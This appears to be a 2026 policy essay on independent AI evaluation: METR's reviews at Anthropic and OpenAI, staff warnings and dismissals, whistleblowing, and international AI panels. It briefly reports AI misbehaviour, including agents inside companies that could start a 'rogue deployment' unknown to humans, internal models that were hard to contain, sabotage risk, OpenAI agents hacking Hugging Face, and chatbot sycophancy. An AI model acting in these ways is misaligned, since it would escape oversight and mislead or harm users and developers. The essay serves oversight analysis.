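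The pilot covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents working inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not yet have made it hard to shut down. METR stood by its conclusions but admitted that its need for good relations with companies had affected its judgement. It said it had sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main findings, and had avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

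In the third and deepest review, METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the increase.

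Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, lists reasons for caution about METR's speedup estimate. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier speed depending on the method, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the reasoning. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable purpose, but a report on fast AI development needs that kind of evidence.

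Anthropic announced still wider access on 15 October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six METR employees had moved into Anthropic's offices, and that Anthropic could still require some redactions.

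### What the reviews changed

METR's advice on gpt-oss-120b reached OpenAI's decision-makers before the release. Anyone can download and retrain this model, so OpenAI had retrained it to see whether an attacker could make it dangerous. The 17 recommendations METR (2025) made about these experiments went to OpenAI's researchers and the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI later published one list of the recommendations it had implemented and another of those it had not. METR's task was to improve the experiments, and it had no say over whether to release the model.

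METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report led to a more specific correction. Anthropic had used a staff survey to argue that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no", and that the survey was too small and too loosely worded to prove much. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, but would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It then published a second review, covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version.

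By then the model, Opus 4.6, had been on sale for months. METR had already reviewed a separate report on whether the model might sabotage its users or developer. The review came out on 12 March, a month after Anthropic finished the report. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but said its confidence was partly based on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. A reviewer advising on whether to release the model would not have had that evidence.

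Anthropic's procedure makes late reviews likely. Outside reviewers may receive a Risk Report up to a week after the board does, after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. Reviewers then have 30 days to comment, so their comments can arrive as late as 37 days after the board received the report. Anthropic wants to move towards finishing outside reviews before the board considers a report, but it has not promised to do so.

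Late reviews can still correct what the public hears. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

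METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the risk from the company's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors it had met that threshold.

METR may have influenced this change, because its staff had been discussing the data with Anthropic since August. But an earlier version of the prospectus had already warned that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Anthropic's researchers had the same data. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus can also be sued, so its lawyers have a reason to be frank whatever an evaluator thinks.

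### Staff fears and the November pause

On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to contain or control them in tests. Some employees thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

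Six days later, Anthropic announced its pause, which was intended to let safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also disclosed a delay in training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

This is the best candidate for a case where people inside a company changed a release. Some staff who had seen the models thought releasing them would be unsafe, and the company then held back. But the decision may have predated the Axios report, and the company was under other pressure to hold back. METR had published its findings on 5 November, and Anthropic had declared its research threshold met on 10 November. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, noted mounting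 criticism from AI safety researchers and campaigners who had once been the company's closest allies.

Amodei had his own reasons, as he had been calling for slower development since September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law with risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside companies and limits on the speed of AI development, and described the company's actions as first steps towards following it voluntarily. None of this identifies a finding that turned a planned release into a pause. Internal test results might identify one, but Anthropic would have to publish them.

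### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found that they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its interests before safety, according to the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

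An employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful work with an evaluator, so part of each account could be true. An outsider would need to see the messages and the rules to judge. But the dismissals could affect outside reviews even if OpenAI was right, because reviewers may rely on what employees tell them. METR's work at Anthropic, for example, drew on interviews with about 15 employees. If OpenAI's staff are unsure which conversations with evaluators could get them fired, they have reason to volunteer less information.

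### Early warnings and divided loyalties

Insiders can act before anyone else knows there is a problem. They can change how a company trains a model, while government testers usually see the model only shortly before release. UK AISI, for example, was still testing Fable 5 when Anthropic launched it. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has a section on how the company reviews models before its own staff use them.

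Early access matters most for models that a company never releases. A rogue deployment could begin inside a developer's own systems before any release. METR could investigate that danger in February only because four companies let it see their internal models.

Reviewers employed by an AI company depend on the people whose plans they may have to oppose, and many own shares in the company. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises the chief executive, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is an employee. Outside evaluators are more independent, though METR has acknowledged how much it needs companies' goodwill.

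Anthropic's policy bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company and says reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for revenue. Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses adopt AI, could still qualify. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies said they each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Accenture can survive without Anthropic, but it sells AI projects and has little to gain from alarming its customers. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluators, what they should see or how they should report.

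Amodei argues that competition can reward good behaviour. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he says, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the pause, so holding back a model need not anger investors. A single rise is weak evidence, though, since investors may have concluded that the unreleased model was very powerful.

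Insiders are therefore most useful for finding problems early and, like government testers, for prompting easy fixes. Anthropic's own policy supports leaving the final judgement to others. It states that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all the main developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate.

### What employees can do instead

An employee whose warning is not acted on can first use the company's complaints procedure. At Anthropic, staff can anonymously report possible breaches of the scaling policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to that officer. A complaint about the officer must also go to a board member. The company promises to investigate, protect the person who made the report from retaliation, and tell the board about any confirmed breach that creates a serious safety risk. At least 200 employees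 can read the full Risk Reports, so many people could challenge a misleading public version.

However, the procedure covers only breaches of the policy, so someone who thinks the company is following rules that are too weak has nothing to report under it. Anthropic also reduced the number of possible breaches when it dropped its promise to pause.

Employees can also go to the authorities. California's SB 53 protects staff who manage the risk of critical incidents. Since August 2026, EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office runs a confidential channel for them. In the United States, an employee who believes a company has misled investors can tell the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which can reward informants. Reporting to the SEC became more relevant to AI safety when Anthropic put its threshold decision in a prospectus.

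Resigning sends a clear signal but ends the employee's access to the models. In May 2024, Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling highly capable AI, resigned and said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee, which can now halt a release. His resignation may have contributed to that decision, but other senior safety staff were also leaving, and OpenAI had just begun training a new model.

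Employees who leave an AI company can lose money by keeping the freedom to criticise it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024, although he expected to lose valuable shares. OpenAI dropped such clauses after they became public. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of leading AI companies asked for a right to warn the public when internal channels fail. Anthropic now promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns.

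Employees owe their company confidentiality about its models. They can say they are worried, but they risk dismissal or a lawsuit if they publish the test results that worry them.

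## International panels and how a missing mandate shapes wording

International panels work mainly from published research, so they have few company secrets to protect. But the rules of the two main AI panels bar their experts from recommending policy, and neither panel has power over any company or state. Critics think these limits affect what the experts write, and accuse the panels of hiding who is responsible for harm, hedging where experts disagree and choosing topics that suit their sponsors.

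### Who controls the text

The *International AI Safety Report* began at Britain's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The British government commissioned it from Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, with the support of 28 countries and the EU. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) wrote in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that Britain had set the procedures on its own and given Bengio full editorial control. The UK government (2025) reported that Bengio and an advisory panel had agreed the procedures by the first full edition, in January 2025.

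The second edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, who gave only technical feedback, and the writers decided what to do with it. UK AISI supplied nine of the secretariat's 14 members.

The UN General Assembly created the other panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, without a vote in August 2025. Under its resolution, the Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 experts, whom the Assembly appoints. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. Bengio chairs this panel too, with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

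In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke writes that governments disagreed about how much influence to have over the UN panel. Oweke had negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, which wanted governments to have a limited say in how the panel ran. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The governments could not agree on detailed rules, so they left the panel to write its own. They can still end the panel, because the Assembly may decide on its future in the session that begins in September 2027.

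The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the usual model for such bodies, gives governments much more control.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set it up | Britain, after the Bletchley summit | The UN General Assembly, in 2025 | Two UN bodies, in 1988 |
| Who chooses the experts | Britain chose the chair; governments nominate advisers | The Secretary-General proposes, the Assembly appoints | Governments nominate authors and elect the leadership |
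| Who controls the text | The chair and the writers | The panel | The authors, but governments approve the summary line by line |
| May it recommend policy? | No | No | Not since its first report |
| Time between main reports | About a year | A year | Five to eight years |

### What governments did with the 2026 reports

Several governments welcomed the February report in ways that did not commit anyone to a policy. Kanishka Narayan and India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote forewords, and India was about to host a summit where the writers would present it. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) web page summarised the findings and named the country's adviser.

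The United States backed the 2025 edition but did not support the February report. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on drafts but declined to sign the final version. The Commerce Department did not explain why. The decision may have had nothing to do with the content, since the United States had also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January. The report made no policy recommendations that Washington could have objected to.

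The UN panel released its preliminary report on 1 July. At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres said the report was going to every government that morning and told governments, "Do not wait" (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). Governments discussed the findings in Geneva on 6 and 7 July at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was "not intended to forge a treaty", according to GDN Online. The dialogue's two co-chairs draft a summary. The co-chairs of the next dialogue, in New York in 2027, must consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities.

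On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. He also wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that the panel gives all countries the same evidence and that they must use it to cooperate, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

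Some of these requests match the panel's findings. The panel had written that companies largely design the methods used to evaluate them, and had described databases of AI incidents. But Guterres was already calling for shared rules on the day the panel published. A UN advisory body had also proposed creating the panel in its work of 2023 and 2024, so the UN's interest in governing AI is older than the panel. OpenAI's agents had also hacked Hugging Face since the panel published. The panel probably gave Guterres better evidence for a position he already held.

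Guterres cannot create the framework himself, and his term ends on 31 December 2026. The American government, which has the most influence over frontier developers, was taking a different approach. In September, President Trump had brought technology executives together to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

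### What governments gain by approving every line

In *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel*, which applies lessons from the climate panel to a planned body on drug-resistant infections, Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell (2025) argue that the people who must act on an assessment should help make it. In the IPCC, 195 governments approve the outline of each report, comment on drafts and then negotiate the summary for policymakers line by line. A government that has accepted a sentence can't easily dismiss it later as foreign propaganda.

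The IPCC's first report, in 1990, became the basis for the talks that produced the UN climate convention two years later. Neither AI panel has achieved nearly as much. But governments had set up the IPCC partly to prepare for a possible treaty, so many of them already wanted one. Approving a finding doesn't guarantee that governments will act on it, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge gaps in how countries have used the reports.

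Line-by-line approval also changes the wording. Mahony's *Policy Relevance and Neutrality* traces the arguments over the "burning embers" chart, which uses colour to show how climate risks grow as temperatures rise. The chart's authors meant the original version, in the 2001 report, to help governments decide for themselves what counted as dangerous warming. An American government reviewer objected that even implying there was enough evidence for such a judgement came too close to prescribing policy. For a later report, the authors proposed linking the chart more closely to the targets of 1.5°C and 2°C. At the approval meeting, Britain, supported by Slovenia, proposed removing all the dotted lines "so as to appear scientifically neutral".

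Some of the IPCC's caution comes from its scientists rather than from governments. Its 2007 report left out some high but very uncertain projections of sea-level rise. Critics said this did a disservice to people who plan coastal defences and need to know about unlikely disasters. Other researchers compared a range of the panel's projections and concluded that its procedures lead it to "err on the side of least drama". Scientists who need to reach agreement tend to leave out the findings that are hardest to agree on, even before governments see the draft.

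Neutral reports can also influence policy without recommending anything. In the IPCC's fifth assessment, many scenarios for limiting warming relied on growing plants for fuel and burying the carbon dioxide from burning them, a technique unproven on a large scale. The assessment presented it as one possible route. Since 2015, governments have increasingly included it in their plans, and Mahony describes concern that the scenarios drew attention away from more radical options.

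Pouget and colleagues wanted the UN to involve governments closely, as the IPCC does, and independent scientists to write a separate, faster report on advanced AI. They warned that a UN panel led only by scientists might weaken the content on AI risks without gaining the political legitimacy that governments' involvement brings. The UN nevertheless chose a panel of scientists.

Speed is a good reason for that choice. The panel published four months after its first meeting. A study it cited found that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would grow about 380-fold during a five-year IPCC cycle, so a summary that took that long to negotiate would describe models no longer in use.

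### Hiding who is responsible

In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) accused the UN panel of describing AI as if nobody had built it. He compared the panel's definition of AI with those of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that pursues "human-defined objectives", but in 2023 it dropped the words "human-defined". The UN panel's definition refers to systems that "perceive, learn and act" and mentions neither objectives nor designers.

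Salvaggio's best example comes from the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), which states that "AI chatbots have developed sycophancy" because people prefer responses that agree with them. Salvaggio objects that training on human feedback strengthened this tendency and that executives chose to release the result. The panel could have written that companies trained chatbots on ratings from people who favoured agreement, then released chatbots that flatter. This version recommends no policy either, so the panel's mandate did not require it to leave the companies out.

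Elsewhere, the panel did say who was responsible. On the same page as the sentence about sycophancy, it wrote that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable". It also wrote that many decisions about safeguards and release "sit inside private firms" and blamed harm mainly on "design and deployment decisions". Salvaggio praises that last phrase but thinks much of the report undermines it.

The panel also did not name the company in one of its gravest examples. It named ASML, TSMC and Nvidia when describing how few firms control the supply of AI chips, and Anthropic when describing a model's skill at finding software flaws. But its account of a 14-year-old boy who died after long conversations with a chatbot refers only to "an engagement-driven AI model". Caution about lawsuits could explain this, because families were already suing chatbot companies. A regulator might have left out the name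 for the same reason.

The ban on prescribing policy has a more visible effect on the panel's remedies. The panel wrote in its United Nations report that "Legal incentives are needed", "Guardrails are needed" and "Proactive investment is needed", but did not say who would have to pass the laws, build the guardrails or provide the money. Every government can agree with such statements and assume that another will act on them. Matt Clifford, by contrast, addressed his recommendations to the British government, which replied to each.

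However, the panel's lack of power is a poor explanation for its definition of AI. The EU's legislators could bind companies, and the definition in their AI Act also omits "human-defined", although it does describe systems as "designed to operate" with some autonomy. Salvaggio's preferred model, the IPCC, also has to avoid prescribing policy, yet it repeatedly attributes global warming to human activity. A neutral panel can therefore identify a cause, though "human activity" doesn't refer to any particular company or country.

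### Caution where experts disagree

Bengio and colleagues wrote in February that, by 2030, AI progress could plausibly "slow or plateau", continue at its current rate or "accelerate dramatically". This range covers almost every possible outcome, so a minister could cite it in support of a large new regulator or of none at all. But Bengio and colleagues also judged that current trends were consistent with continued improvement, and they used new forecasting research to give more specific scenarios.

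The UN panel described its report as a "broad consensus" and said that no member had to endorse every point. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected that the panel was supposed to record disagreement as well as agreement, but had smoothed the disagreements over. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel.

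The criticism is only partly fair. On economics, the United Nations report gives forecasts that range from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output if machines do nearly all work. It cites both a study that found a 15% relative fall in employment among young Americans in jobs exposed to AI and Danish data that show almost no effect. Readers can see that studies disagree, but they cannot tell where the panel's members disagree. For example, the panel warned that weak risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" but did not say how many of its 40 members thought this likely.

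Bengio and Ressa were blunter when they spoke for themselves. In a United Nations (2026) press release issued with the report, Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Ressa said the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" were too high. They had the same evidence as the panel and no more power, but they did not need 38 colleagues to agree. People also tend to speak more strongly in press releases than in scientific reports. Still, the contrast suggests that the need for consensus caused more of the panel's caution than the missing mandate did.

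Having to make a decision can force people to be more definite. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. The companies were uncertain, but they had to release their models with extra safeguards, release them without, or wait. The UN panel only informs governments, so it could report its uncertainty without choosing a response. It listed the misuse of chemical and biological technologies among the subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions.

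An assessor can go further than that without having the power to decide. If the UN panel could make recommendations, it could say that the evidence was weak and still advise companies to keep the safeguards until better evidence arrived. *AI 2027*, which nobody commissioned, described the end of humanity month by month, so a missing mandate doesn't always lead to caution.

### Topics that suit the sponsor

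In February 2025, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee. The institute would study serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and a new team would work with the Home Office on crime. It would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which Kyle said other programmes in his department were dealing with.

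As the sponsor, Kyle openly chose the assessor's topics, but his motives are harder to establish. He cited public expectations and the growth over 18 months of AI abilities that matter for national security. He may also have wanted to stay close to the new American administration. Three days before he announced the new name, Britain and the United States had both declined to sign an international declaration on AI at a summit in Paris. Kyle kept at least some speculative risks on the agenda. In the same letter, he used Bengio's 2025 report to argue that the government must consider dangers from the models themselves, as well as from people who misuse them.

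Kyle could make the change by announcement because no statute sets out what the institute must study. If Parliament had written bias into the institute's duties, he would have needed Parliament to remove it. Such a law could protect an institute's research topics without giving it any power over companies.

The *International AI Safety Report* narrowed its scope a year later. The 2025 edition had covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but the 2026 edition left these out to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems. Dividing the work with the UN is a simpler explanation for this choice than influence from British ministers, which a reader might suspect here too because most of the secretariat works for UK AISI. In August 2024, six months before Kyle's announcement, Pouget and colleagues had proposed a broad UN assessment and a narrow one on advanced AI. Bengio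 and colleagues said that the narrower scope would complement the work of the UN panel, which did go on to cover bias, privacy and the environment.

The UN panel named Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder, as donors. Tucker and colleagues complained that the panel did not disclose how much each had given or on what conditions, but they found no evidence that donors had influenced the text. They also noted that the panel's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophe matches the research interests of some of its best-known members, and asked the panel to explain how it ranked its topics. Oweke adds that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies.

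Two passages in the United Nations report favour the UN. The panel called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous talks between AI developers, governments and scientists, after describing the existing venues as "thematic, partial and ad hoc". It also wrote that a global AI fund proposed by Guterres, who recommends the panel's members, "may help". Both opinions are close to policy recommendations and would please the organisation that created the panel, though the panel expressed them mildly and may have good reasons for them.

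The panel's remit also excludes military AI. When Guterres described three AI risks to peace to the Security Council in November, he began with the use of AI in war, so the shared evidence he urged governments to use does not cover the first risk he listed.

### Reasons to keep reports neutral

Defenders of neutral reports argue that rival governments will keep reading them. The UN panel has members from China, Russia and the United States, and a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai described the panel's report as independent, scientific and non-politicised. A Chinese institution would have found it harder to write this about a report that told the Chinese government what to do, though one university's opinion does not show what that government thinks.

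The February report was neutral, but the United States still did not back it. A government that is withdrawing from international bodies may reject a report whatever it contains. Avoiding recommendations gives governments one less reason to stop reading, but it cannot make them want to cooperate.

Defenders also point out that bodies with power soften or withhold findings. The US government halted CAISI's publications and did not explain its June export order. The objections to the IPCC's chart came from governments, which have power over climate policy.

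The power to enforce can give a regulator reasons to be vague. A regulator that calls a model dangerous risks a court challenge and must explain why people can still buy it. A panel that cannot ban anything does not have to explain that, so it could describe the danger more plainly if its members agreed.

### Separating the mandate from money and politics

The IPCC's early history comes closest to showing what happens when an assessor loses a mandate. Its founders asked it to make recommendations, including on what a climate convention might contain, and one of its working groups debated policy options for the first report. In 1990, governments moved the negotiations to a separate committee. By the second report, in 1995, the same working group had the drier subject of the "economic and social dimensions" of climate change. Losing the mandate clearly changed what the group wrote about. But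 the IPCC lost it because developing countries did not want a body dominated by experts from richer countries to design climate policy, and that distrust could have made the experts more careful even if they had kept their mandate.

Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer helped write both the 2025 California report, which gave policy advice, and the February 2026 international report, which did not. The reports' different mandates may explain this, but they also had different co-authors, sponsors and readers.

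An experiment could remove most of these differences. Researchers would give several teams of experts the same evidence about a model, the same fee and the same deadline. They would tell half the teams, chosen at random, that a regulator would act on their conclusions, and the other half that their reports were for information only. Readers who did not know what each team had been told would then record how often each report named a responsible company, how much it hedged and which risks it left out. A second version could vary the sponsor and keep the mandate the same. The weakness is that experts in an experiment don't risk a lawsuit or the loss of next year's budget.

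Real institutions face those pressures, so a change in the law would provide more realistic evidence. If Parliament gave UK AISI power over releases while Japan's institute stayed advisory, researchers could compare both institutes' reports from before and after the change. If the share of harmful findings that named a developer rose from 30% to 45% in Britain and from 30% to 38% in Japan, the new power might explain seven points of Britain's 15-point rise, because Japan's share rose by eight points without it. That estimate would be doubtful if Parliament had also raised the institute's budget or a new minister had changed its priorities. To separate the effect of money, researchers would need a case in which an institute got a larger budget but no new powers.
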